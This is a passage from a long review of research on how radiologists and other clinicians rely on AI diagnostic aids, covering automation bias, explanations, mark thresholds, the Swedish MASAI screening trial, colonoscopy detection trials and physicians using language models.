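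Nobody diagnosed the X-rays without advice, so some of the physicians who were wrong both times may have been unable to make the diagnosis regardless of the advice. Gaube and colleagues counted all of them as susceptible to wrong advice. They also concluded that susceptibility varies widely between individuals, and found that none of the personal characteristics they measured, including years of experience, predicted it.

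Each radiologist received only two wrong pieces of advice, so much of this variation may be luck. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of resisting each one, 25% would resist both and 25% would resist neither, which is close to the 28% for each in the experiment. A measure this noisy would be unlikely to reveal a real effect of experience.

The radiologists also rated the advice lower in quality when they believed it came from an AI system, but the label did not significantly affect their diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians' stated trust in a machine is therefore a poor guide to how far they will follow its advice.

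*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) bears on the claim that less specialised physicians gain most from correct advice. The experiment again compared radiologists with internal and emergency physicians, but this time all of the advice was right. The researchers varied whether an annotation on the X-ray showed where the abnormality was. Annotations improved the non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.66% and the radiologists' by 3.41%.

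Only the first of these improvements was statistically significant, but the two estimates are close, so this does not establish that the groups differed. The experiment also had no unaided condition, so it measured the benefit of adding an annotation to correct advice, not the benefit of the advice itself. Radiologists had less room to improve because they already diagnosed most of the X-rays correctly. On the most difficult X-ray, the annotation seemed to help them substantially too.

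### Does experience just make the task easier?

That last result raises the objection that experience may matter only because it makes a case easier for the reader, in which case the difficulty of the task still determines reliance. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* makes a similar assumption. It controls for recent practice because radiologists who have just read many mammograms may spot abnormalities faster and more accurately without extra mental effort.

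Experience also reduces the effect without removing it, which counts against the view that experience decides how much readers rely on the machine. Dratsch's very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Ten breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience took part in an eye-tracking experiment by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, described in *Automation bias in action*. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when these readers used the aid, they found fewer of the cancers it had missed than they did when reading alone.

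To separate experience from difficulty, researchers need to know how each reader does on the same case without the aid. A 2026 experiment led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan measured this for part of its test. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read 200 mammograms. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI system's ratings by one category, making them wrong but plausible. In half of these cases the radiologists saw the rating before deciding, and in the other half they gave their own reading first.

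When the wrong rating came first, the least experienced pair followed it in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced pair in 30.0%. When it came second, the least experienced pair abandoned a correct judgement in 38.3% of cases and the most experienced pair in 28.3%. Less experienced readers presumably had fewer correct first judgements to abandon, so the difference between the pairs would probably have been larger as a share of those judgements.

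But the percentages represent 23 and 17 cases out of 60, each from a pair of radiologists, and a difference of six cases could easily reflect one person's habits. The researchers advise caution about the comparison by experience. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* also recorded readings before and after AI output, but its ten readers were all residents with 3 to 12 months' experience in breast imaging, which is too narrow a range to compare novices with specialists.

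In the aneurysm experiment, the three groups were equally accurate on the falsely marked cases when they worked alone, but only the less experienced readers changed their ratings. How hard the cases were to read unaided, at least as measured by the share of correct answers, can't explain that difference. This is the best evidence that experience has its own effect on reliance.

However, two readers can correctly call the same artery normal for different reasons. One noticed the widening and recognised it as harmless, while the other never noticed it. If the aid then marks the widening, the second reader has to judge it for the first time, so the mark is much harder for him to check, even though both readers found the scan equally easy to call normal.

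On this account, the difficulty of checking depends on the reader as well as the image, which brings the view closer to the task-based one. A radiologist who dismisses a false mark on a mammogram might accept one on a brain scan because she has seen fewer harmless variants there. Years in the profession would then only roughly indicate who is safe from over-reliance. The hospital records in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* fit this loosely. Physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of automated reports, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%.

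## The view that the tool's output decides

Other researchers think overreliance depends on what the aid shows, when it shows it and which mistakes it makes. If they are right, a radiologist can read the same mammogram more or less safely depending on how the manufacturer has set up the software.

The best argument for this view is that the same readers, using the same program on the same type of image, can respond in opposite ways to the program's two kinds of mistake. Experience can't explain that difference, because the readers are the same. Taib and colleagues at the University of Nottingham found such a difference in an eye-tracking experiment published in the journal Radiology in July 2026.

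### Missed cancers and false marks

The ten readers worked in the NHS Breast Screening Programme. They read 60 mammograms without an aid and, six weeks later, read the same 60 with a commercial program made by Lunit. The program scores suspicious regions from 0 to 100, and readers saw a mark on any region that scored 10 or more.

The researchers chose mammograms on which the program was often wrong. It had marked the cancer in 26 of them and missed it in 14. Another 14 had false marks but no cancer, and only 6 had neither cancer nor marks.

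| Mammograms | Measure | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 with a cancer the aid missed | Median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| 14 normal, with false marks | Median specificity | 21% | 39% |

A typical reader found about 10 of the 14 cancers the aid missed when reading alone, but only 5 or 6 when using the aid. On the falsely marked mammograms, the typical reader correctly cleared 3 alone and 5 or 6 with the aid. Readers therefore recalled fewer of these women when they saw the false marks, whereas automation bias should have led to more needless recalls.

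Taib and colleagues suggest that readers may simply dismiss false marks, but readers may instead be responding to the score that came with each mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when they worked alone. Only two did so with the aid, although it had put three marks on the images. The marks had scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Such low scores could have reassured readers who were inclined to recall the woman, in which case they were following the aid rather than overruling it.

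Because every reader worked unaided first, the aid may not account for all of the change between rounds. Anything that made readers recall fewer women in the second round would have lowered sensitivity and raised specificity. But a fall of 32 percentage points seems too large for six weeks of ordinary practice to explain, so the aid probably caused most of it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* treats the result only as a signal, because the experiment was small and deliberately included many errors. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little experience with such aids. The fall also applies only to cancers that the program misses, which appear in a small minority of mammograms in ordinary screening.

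False marks misled the inexperienced readers in the aneurysm experiment, and in Dratsch's experiment even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong BI-RADS categories. A BI-RADS category already gives an assessment, whereas readers must still judge for themselves what a mark with a low score means. This difference fits the view that the tool's output determines how much clinicians rely on it, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

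### What the eye tracking adds

A reader can miss a cancer by not looking at it, or by looking at it and dismissing it. Taib and colleagues conclude that readers searched less when the aid failed to mark the right place. Readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second when the aid had missed the cancer, compared with 0.47 when they worked alone, or about 13 fixations instead of 14 over a 30-second reading.

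This is weak evidence that readers failed to look. The rate is an average over the whole reading, so it doesn't show whether anyone's gaze reached the cancer. Readers might have found the cancer with the lost fixation, or they might have looked straight at it, seen no mark there and decided it was harmless. To tell these apart, researchers need to compare how long readers looked at the cancer in each round.

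On the falsely marked mammograms, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, which Taib and colleagues interpret as a quicker, more superficial review of the marks. AuntMinnie's report and Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* report the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports them for the false marks. The shorter fixations are therefore not evidence that readers looked at the missed cancers and dismissed them too quickly.

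The researchers also report that gaze changed only when the aid was wrong. This is puzzling, because readers couldn't tell whether an unmarked mammogram contained a cancer. If the lack of a mark made them search less, they should also have searched less on the normal mammograms the aid had cleared. But the experiment included only six of these, so it could easily have missed the change.

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, provides better evidence on where readers look. Twelve radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without AI support, according to HealthDay's *AI Support Improves Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy in Mammography*. *Sharper Screening AI Boosts Radiologist Accuracy and Focus* reports that their fixations covered less of the breast when they had AI support,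 while their average reading time hardly changed (30.8 seconds with it and 29.4 without). They spent more of that time on the regions the AI had marked, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*.

In this experiment, the radiologists became more accurate overall. The output therefore seems to influence where they look. Looking longer at marked regions helps if the cancer is in one of them, but leaves less time to find it if it is elsewhere.

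### Explanations and wrong advice

Some aids also show what their output is based on. Two early experiments found little evidence that these explanations help clinicians notice mistakes, despite the hopes of developers and regulators.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They judged two cases without AI, three with an ordinary AI model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half also saw heatmaps highlighting the parts of an image that influenced the model.

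In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith give the example of a model that rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmap could have revealed the problem because it highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density.

Unaided accuracy was 73.0%. The ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. This improvement of about 2 points from heatmaps was not significant (the confidence interval ran from 2.7 points of harm to 7.2 points of benefit). The heatmaps clearly did not undo all of the loss caused by the biased model, but they may have undone more than half of it.

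To use a heatmap that highlights a bone, a clinician has to work out that the model is responding to the patient's age. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of the participants had not known that a model could be systematically biased in this way.

Prinster and colleagues compared two types of explanation in a 2024 experiment. They gave 132 radiologists and 88 internal or emergency medicine physicians eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was wrong for two of the X-rays. Some participants saw local explanations, which were boxes around the relevant parts of the X-ray. Others saw global explanations, which compared the X-ray with a typical example of the suggested diagnosis. The table gives the share of correct diagnoses.

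| Advice | Local explanations | Global explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises this experiment as showing that local explanations improved accuracy, but this happened only when the advice was right. When it was wrong, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two types of explanation. Participants considered the advice for about four seconds less when they saw boxes, and agreed with it more quickly whether or not it was correct. Changing the explanation changed accuracy by at most 8 percentage points, while accuracy with right and wrong advice differed by 59 to 69 points. Because nobody worked without advice, that gap again combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice.

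Later results are mixed. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions on chest X-rays when the AI highlighted parts of the image than when they used the same AI without highlighting. They became more likely to follow correct output and to overrule wrong output, which is the purpose of an explanation. But *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which AI output raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding highlighting raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement.

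The largest reduction in overreliance was in the 2026 Milan experiment with altered AI ratings. AuntMinnieEurope reports that when radiologists saw the rating before making their own judgement, they followed wrong ratings in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. When they saw it afterwards, they abandoned a correct judgement in 33.9% of cases without heatmaps and 17.2% with them.

However, the radiologists saw the heatmaps last, on their third reading of the same 200 mammograms, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The effect was also smaller in the researchers' adjusted analysis, where the odds of following a wrong rating were 44% lower with heatmaps. That would reduce the rate from 36.1% to about 24%, not 17.8%.

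The way the researchers created the errors may also have made them easier to spot. They changed the ratings, but the heatmaps presumably still came from the original program, so a heatmap could contradict the altered rating beside it. When a real program makes a mistake, its heatmap usually reflects the same mistake. However, *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that correct explanations beside wrong AI advice misled people into agreeing with the advice, so a contradiction does not always make people suspicious.

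Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom considered it important that AI explain its diagnosis. Half of the physicians trusted false diagnoses across the types of explanation tested. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier work that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give the advice, but doesn't necessarily help them tell right advice from wrong. The experiments conflict, so a manufacturer can't assume that adding a heatmap will make an aid safer.

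### Where to set the threshold

If missing marks do more harm than false ones, manufacturers could lower the score at which a mark appears. Lowering it from 10 to 5, for example, would add a mark to a cancer that scores 7, but also to every harmless shadow that scores between 5 and 10.

Taib and colleagues recommend that manufacturers reduce missed cancers without increasing the number of marks. This requires a more accurate program, since lowering an existing program's threshold always adds marks. In their experiment, the median reading time rose from 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. Mammograms with many suspicious regions probably take longer to read anyway, so the marks may not have caused all of that difference.

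Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more cancers. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* applied a program's scores to past mammograms of women whom radiologists had recalled. Even a cutoff of 1 on a scale from 0 to 95 would have prevented 30.1% of the false-positive recalls but lowered sensitivity from 96.7% to 91.1%, missing about 17 more of the 305 malignant lesions. No radiologist saw these scores, so the figures don't account for how radiologists would have responded to them.

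*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined how readers respond to a machine's opinion. Two readers normally assess each screening mammogram, and the researchers replaced the first with an AI program. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the correct decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the program rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the program (80.8% against 85.0%), because its threshold was poorly chosen and readers' willingness to overrule it did not make up for the extra false alarms.

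A threshold can also determine how many people read a mammogram. In *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, Conti, Capetti and colleagues describe the Swedish screening trial MASAI, in which an AI program rated each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those rated 10, and one read the rest. This saves a lot of work, but if the program underrates a cancer and the only radiologist misses it, there is no second reader to find it.

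### Advice before or after the first reading

In the Milan experiment, radiologists followed a wrong AI rating in 65 of 180 cases when they saw it before making their own judgement, and abandoned a correct judgement in 61 of 180 when they saw it afterwards. These similar rates give little support to the advice of Pesapane, who led the experiment. He recommends that radiologists form their own reading before they open the AI output, and calls this the easiest protection available.

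Some of the 65 errors might have happened without the aid, whereas all 61 reversals began with a correct answer. Reading the image first therefore gave little visible protection against wrong ratings. It may still protect against missed cancers, because the radiologist has already searched the whole image, but the experiment tested only wrong ratings.

A quick look at the image first may not be enough. Participants in Prinster's experiment opened the X-ray before they saw the advice, but they didn't have to record a diagnosis. When the advice was wrong, they reached the correct diagnosis only about a quarter of the time. A second look doesn't always lead to a fresh examination either. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* found that when residents changed only their confidence after seeing the AI output, the main reason was that they trusted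 the AI more than their own judgement.

Reading images before seeing the aid's marks is practical in mammography. Conti and colleagues report that radiologists in the MASAI trial read each examination first without the marks and then with them. But the trial compared the whole procedure with ordinary double reading, so it can't show how much the order contributed. A drawback of this order is that the aid can't shorten the first search, because the radiologist has to search every image in full and then consider the marks.

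### Withholding uncertain output

An aid could also show nothing when its output is likely to be wrong, though there is less evidence for this than for the other choices. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* says researchers are still studying the use of AI only where it is likely to help, and whether to show its output immediately or on request.

The first difficulty with withholding uncertain output is that readers could mistake a blank screen for a normal result. In the Nottingham experiment, the absence of a mark seems to have made readers less likely to find a cancer. An aid that withholds its output would therefore have to show clearly that it has not assessed the image. Readers would also lose its help on doubtful images, where they may need it most.

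Withholding output also works only if the program can identify its likely mistakes. The program scored the regions containing the 14 missed cancers in Nottingham too low to mark them, so it may have treated them as clearly normal rather than uncertain. Similarly, a program that has learned to associate old age with pneumonia, like Jabbour's biased model, can give a wrong answer with high confidence. Prinster and colleagues displayed a randomly chosen confidence level with each piece of advice, so their experiment can't show whether an accurate one would help clinicians decide when to trust the aid.

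### Why these experiments cannot rank tasks

All of these experiments compare different outputs within one diagnostic task. They can show that one way of marking mammograms is safer than another, but not whether clinicians rely on machine output more with mammograms than with ECGs or drug alerts. Even if a lower threshold prevented some omission errors in mammography, reading mammograms could still be riskier than reading ECGs with the worst available software.

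A fair comparison of tasks would require aids that have the same error rate and present their output in a similar way and at the same stage of the reading. This is hard because mammography aids usually mark places on an image, while ECG software names a diagnosis. The output can also change how hard checking is, as the difference between false and missing marks shows, so an experiment that varies the marks doesn't completely separate the effect of the output from that of the task.

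Defenders of the view can reply that the same problem affects claims that image reading is especially risky. The Nottingham aid was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms, and the single diagnoses in Novotny's experiment were wrong for half of the ECGs. Jabbour's biased model lowered overall diagnostic accuracy by 11 percentage points, while the Nottingham aid lowered sensitivity by 32 points on the cancers it had missed. The experiments differed in their readers, outputs and measures as well as their tasks, so the larger fall does not show that mammograms make clinicians more reliant on machine output than cases of respiratory failure do.

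## The view that reliance in image reading is mostly useful

The researchers chose the mammograms so that the Nottingham aid would be wrong on almost half of them. In ordinary use a good aid is right far more often, so a clinician who follows it usually reaches the right answer. Some researchers conclude that reliance on such aids does more good than harm, and that clinicians lose more by ignoring correct output than by accepting wrong output.

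### When following the aid pays

Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 scans and gets 85% of them right, while an aid gets 95% right. Alone, she makes 150 errors. If she always adopts the aid's answer, she makes 50. Suppose she would have read 40 of those 50 scans correctly by herself. The aid then overturned 40 of her correct judgements but corrected 140 wrong ones. A study that counted only the correct judgements overturned would make the aid look harmful, even though it cut her errors by two-thirds.

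Partial reliance is worse here. The radiologist and the aid disagree on 180 scans. If she sides with the aid on a random half of them, she corrects 70 errors and adds 20, which leaves her with 100 errors. She does better only if she can tell which disagreements the aid got wrong.

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, and the conclusion can reverse if they are not. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients have the disease and the errors fall like this:

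| | Missed disease | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Aid | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The aid is still right 95% of the time, mostly because it rarely raises a false alarm. Following it spares 130 healthy patients a false alarm but misses the disease in 30 more patients. This does more harm than good if a missed disease is more than about 4.3 times as harmful as a false alarm (130 divided by 30), which is easy to believe of cancer. The aid may also be weak on some recognisable kind of scan, such as those taken after surgery. If it is right on only 60% of these, the radiologist should overrule it on them and follow it on other scans.

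In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, the older version of a commercial program gave its highest score, 10, to 87.1% of cancers found at screening and 45.0% of interval cancers, which come to light after a normal screening result and before the next screening. A radiologist who treated every lower score as normal would have missed about 13% of the cancers found at screening. But the program also gave its top score to many mammograms on which screening had missed a cancer, so the program and radiologists make partly different mistakes. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening but to no larger a share of the interval cancers.

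Some aids are less accurate than the clinicians who use them. AuntMinnieEurope's *Residents outperform AI on intracranial hemorrhage detection* describes a Geneva study of 2,153 emergency head scans in which a commercial program detected bleeding less well than the doctors on call. AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* reports that radiologists at the University of Maryland outperformed the program when each worked alone, and that using it did not improve their performance. Following aids like these more often would probably have made the doctors' readings less accurate.

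### The Swedish screening trial

The main support for this view is MASAI, a Swedish trial in which an AI program's risk score decided whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to ordinary reading by two radiologists without AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the follow-up results.

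| Outcome | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, because finding more cancers at screening does not prove that fewer were missed. The researchers decided in advance to call the new procedure "non-inferior", or acceptably close to the old one, if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in this rate. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower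 to 18% higher, which meets the criterion but does not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

The trial's designers wanted to take advantage of the bias that AI introduces, according to its first report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023). Radiologists therefore knew the program's risk score from the start of each reading, although its marks stayed hidden until the end. They should recall fewer healthy women if they know that a group of mammograms contains few cancers, and miss fewer cancers if they know that it contains many.

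In their interim figures, from the first 80,000 women, the score strongly predicted whether radiologists found cancer. Among women who scored 10, they found 208 cancers in 2,875 examinations, or one in 14. Among those who scored 1 to 7, they found 6 in 30,464, or about one in 5,000. It therefore looks very safe to expect a low-scored mammogram to be normal. The comparison is slightly circular, though, because it counts only the cancers that radiologists found, and a low score may have made them less likely to find one.

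The trial supports selective reliance, in which experienced radiologists often overrule the program's strongest warnings. The radiologists were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false positive, yet they recalled only 38.9% of the women flagged this way. At the interim stage, they had recalled 189 of 490, and 136 of the 189 had cancer. Recalling the other 301 would have added more than a third to all recalls in the AI group.

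Lång and colleagues thought the AI information had not caused harmful automation bias, because the false-positive rate did not rise. However, that rate could reveal only commission errors. Omission errors would appear later as interval cancers, and the final results are reassuring about those too, at least on average.

Other screening studies support the same conclusion. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites two non-randomised studies in which detection rose by 17% and 18% with AI support. In an earlier Swedish study, covered in 2023 in AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*, a program alone, or a program and one radiologist, did about as well as two radiologists.

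### Colonoscopy trials

Most trials of CADe in colonoscopy have found that it increases the adenoma detection rate. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the results of trials led by Repici and by Wang. The Hospitalist (2025) describes COLO-DETECT, a trial at 12 National Health Service hospitals in England. Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues (2025), in *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, tested the same device at four Danish centres, but did not assign patients completely at random.

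| Trial | Patients | ADR without CADe | ADR with CADe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repici | 685 | 40.4% | 54.8% |
| Wang | 1,058 | 20.3% | 29.1% |
| COLO-DETECT | 2,032 | 48.4% | 56.6% |
| Lagström | 795 | 46.6% | 59.1% |

In the Danish trial, endoscopists removed harmless tissue at about the same rate with the aid (15.1%) as without it (17.1%), so these gains did not come from removing whatever the software marked. The ADR rose significantly only among endoscopists who had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies. That doesn't fit the expectation that novices benefit most, although the novice group may have been too small to show a clear effect.

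Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* mentions an analysis of 43 trials that also found that doctors detected more polyps with AI. However, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite a 2023 trial by Ladabaum and colleagues that found no detection benefit from the same class of aid. That trial was pragmatic, meaning it tested the aid under everyday conditions. COLO-DETECT was also pragmatic and did find a gain, so everyday conditions alone can't explain the difference.

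It's also unclear how much the extra adenomas matter. Nabil Mansour, a gastroenterologist who was not involved in COLO-DETECT, told The Hospitalist that most studies found the improvement mainly in polyps smaller than 5 mm, and that nobody yet knows whether removing more of these prevents cancer or deaths. Medtronic, which makes the device, supported the trial. The endoscopists knew when the aid was on, which could have changed how carefully they looked.

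### Clinicians who rely too little

The screening trials show that aided readers can do better than unaided ones, but not whether relying more on the aid would have improved their results further. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) addressed this question by asking 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees to decide from head scans whether 50 patients had bleeding in the skull. Each participant read every case in three separate sessions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the image.

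Rejecting correct AI advice harmed diagnostic performance more than accepting wrong advice did, and it was associated with high uncertainty. Annotations reduced underreliance and improved performance, especially on difficult cases with bleeding. The study's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size or the AI's error rate.

The error rate matters because an accurate aid gives clinicians many more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. Suppose the AI was right on 45 of the 50 cases. If a clinician wrongly rejected its advice on 10% of those 45, she would make 4.5 errors on average. If wrong advice misled her on 60% of the other 5, she would make 3. Underreliance would cause more errors in total, even though she was six times as likely to err when the advice was wrong. The title's claim and the findings from experiments on wrong advice could therefore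 both be true.

In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) found underreliance across a wider range of tasks. They pooled six experiments in which more than 300 clinicians assessed knee scans, spinal X-rays, ECGs or endoscopy images. The clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw simulated AI advice that was right about 80% of the time, and then gave a final answer. When the advice contradicted their diagnosis, they kept it 72% of the time.

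Much of this stubbornness was useful, because clinicians who started with the right answer usually kept it when the advice was wrong. But overall, those who started with a wrong answer also kept it more often than they corrected it. Accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points on average in the pooled results (the abstract gives 2). Cabitza and colleagues conclude that ignoring correct advice was the more common and more consequential problem.

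The 72% figure alone can't establish that, because keeping one's own answer is an error only when that answer is wrong. In two of the experiments, the AI was less accurate than the average participant, so clinicians had good reason to prefer their own answers. Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice may also have made them more reluctant to change their minds.

One possible cause of the underreliance is that people forgive machines less readily. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* cites research in which physicians and patients tolerated errors less from AI than from human doctors, and trust fell quickly after a mistake and was hard to restore. But in the 2021 chest X-ray experiment, radiologists' lower opinion of AI advice made no significant difference to their accuracy, so distrust may not explain much of the underreliance.

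### Doctors with a language model

An influential example of unused advice comes from a trial by Goh and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, in which 50 physicians worked through written cases without images. All had their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Raters scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing who had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

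The gap suggests that the physicians could have scored much higher by relying on the model more. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked the model poor questions, but the trial did not test either explanation. If poor questions were the cause, the physicians did not underrely on good advice, because they never received it.

The trial also tested just one early model on six cases. In later studies, models have scored higher, while doctors' results have been mixed. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Nori and colleagues in which an AI system correctly diagnosed at least 80% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. But the physicians were generalists, the study barred them from using search engines or asking colleagues, and the system's developer ran the comparison.

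In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI report findings*, radiologists' accuracy rose from 74.6% to 90.6% when they saw diagnoses and reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a newer model than GPT-4. Their reading time fell from 61 to 53 seconds. The null result with GPT-4 therefore doesn't rule out clinicians using a language model well.

Another trial shows why physicians shouldn't follow a model blindly. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that researchers gave 44 physicians access to model suggestions. For some of them, the suggestions contained serious, deliberate errors in three of six cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately, although all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Without an untrained group, the trial can't show whether the course gave any protection.

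### What the averages leave out

Critics of this view can accept all of the gains and still object that an average combines patients whom the aid helped with patients whom it harmed. In MASAI, radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers than those in the control group. The difference would be the same whether the aid helped them find 76 extra cancers without causing them to miss any, or helped them find 100 extra and caused them to miss 24 that they would otherwise have found.

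The interval cancer rate does not separate these possibilities either, since a cancer that radiologists dismissed because of a low score can be offset by another that they found early. Researchers would need unaided readings of the same mammograms to identify the harm. The Nottingham experiment had such readings, and its aided readers missed many cancers they had previously found. Both results can hold if an aid's misses are rare enough in practice for the benefits to outweigh them.

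Averages can also hide differences between readers and between diseases. Axis Imaging News' *How AI Tools Impact Radiologists Differently* reports that researchers at Harvard, MIT and Stanford found AI made some radiologists' interpretations worse. In the brain MRI study, accuracy improved for every type of disease except subarachnoid haemorrhage, a form of bleeding around the brain, mainly because junior radiologists did not improve on it.

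A second objection is that none of these trials measured how well clinicians performed without the aid after a period of using it. Their gains are therefore compatible with the decline in unaided performance that a Polish study reported in colonoscopy. In MASAI, the same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide whether to work with or without AI. If using the program had made them worse at reading alone, that would have lowered the control group's results and made the program look better than it was.

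There is no obvious sign that this happened, as the control group's detection rate was 5.1 per 1,000 in the interim analysis and 5.0 in the full one. The AI group's advantage, however, grew from 20% to 29%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to work with the program and come to trust it more as recalled women turned out to have cancer. Growing trust is useful while the program is right, but Lång and colleagues had already warned that evidence of safety could lead to over-reliance over time.

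### A warning from older software

Hospitals in the United States widely adopted an earlier generation of CADe for mammography in the 2000s, after studies suggested that it would help radiologists find more cancers. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms that radiologists read with the software to 130,000 that they read without it.

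Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women both with and without the software. Sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without it, and specificity was almost identical. Among radiologists who had worked both ways, sensitivity was significantly lower with the software. This was not a randomised trial, so differences between the women or the clinics could have affected the comparison, but it showed no sign of the expected benefit.

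Lång and colleagues cite another discouraging study of the older software, in which Fenton and colleagues found that detection of in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, rose by 34% after clinics introduced it, while detection of invasive cancers did not rise. Lång and colleagues add that the software increased false positives and costs, and that its use in screening ultimately could not be justified.

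Current programs are more accurate, and MASAI is much stronger evidence than Lehman and colleagues' comparison because it assigned women at random. But all of MASAI's readings were done at one centre, where 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' screening experience. The radiologists also followed rules about when to turn on the marks and which women to recall. A clinic that installs the same program with less experienced readers, or without those rules, can't assume it will get the same results.

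## Whether image reading is more prone than other diagnostic tasks

Researchers have mostly studied reliance one task at a time, which makes it hard to test the common claim that image reading causes the most reliance. The claim can only be true if clinicians follow wrong output less often in other tasks, so evidence from those tasks matters as much as evidence from imaging. Heart tracings and written cases are especially useful comparisons because clinicians look at a tracing but hardly have to search it, and a written case may involve no image at all.

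### Heart tracings in ordinary practice

Many ECG machines print a diagnosis, which the physician should correct if it is wrong. Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, examined how often physicians failed to do so. They reread 2,298 ECGs from 1,085 patients in which the computer had diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The computer was wrong on 442 ECGs (19%) from 382 patients.

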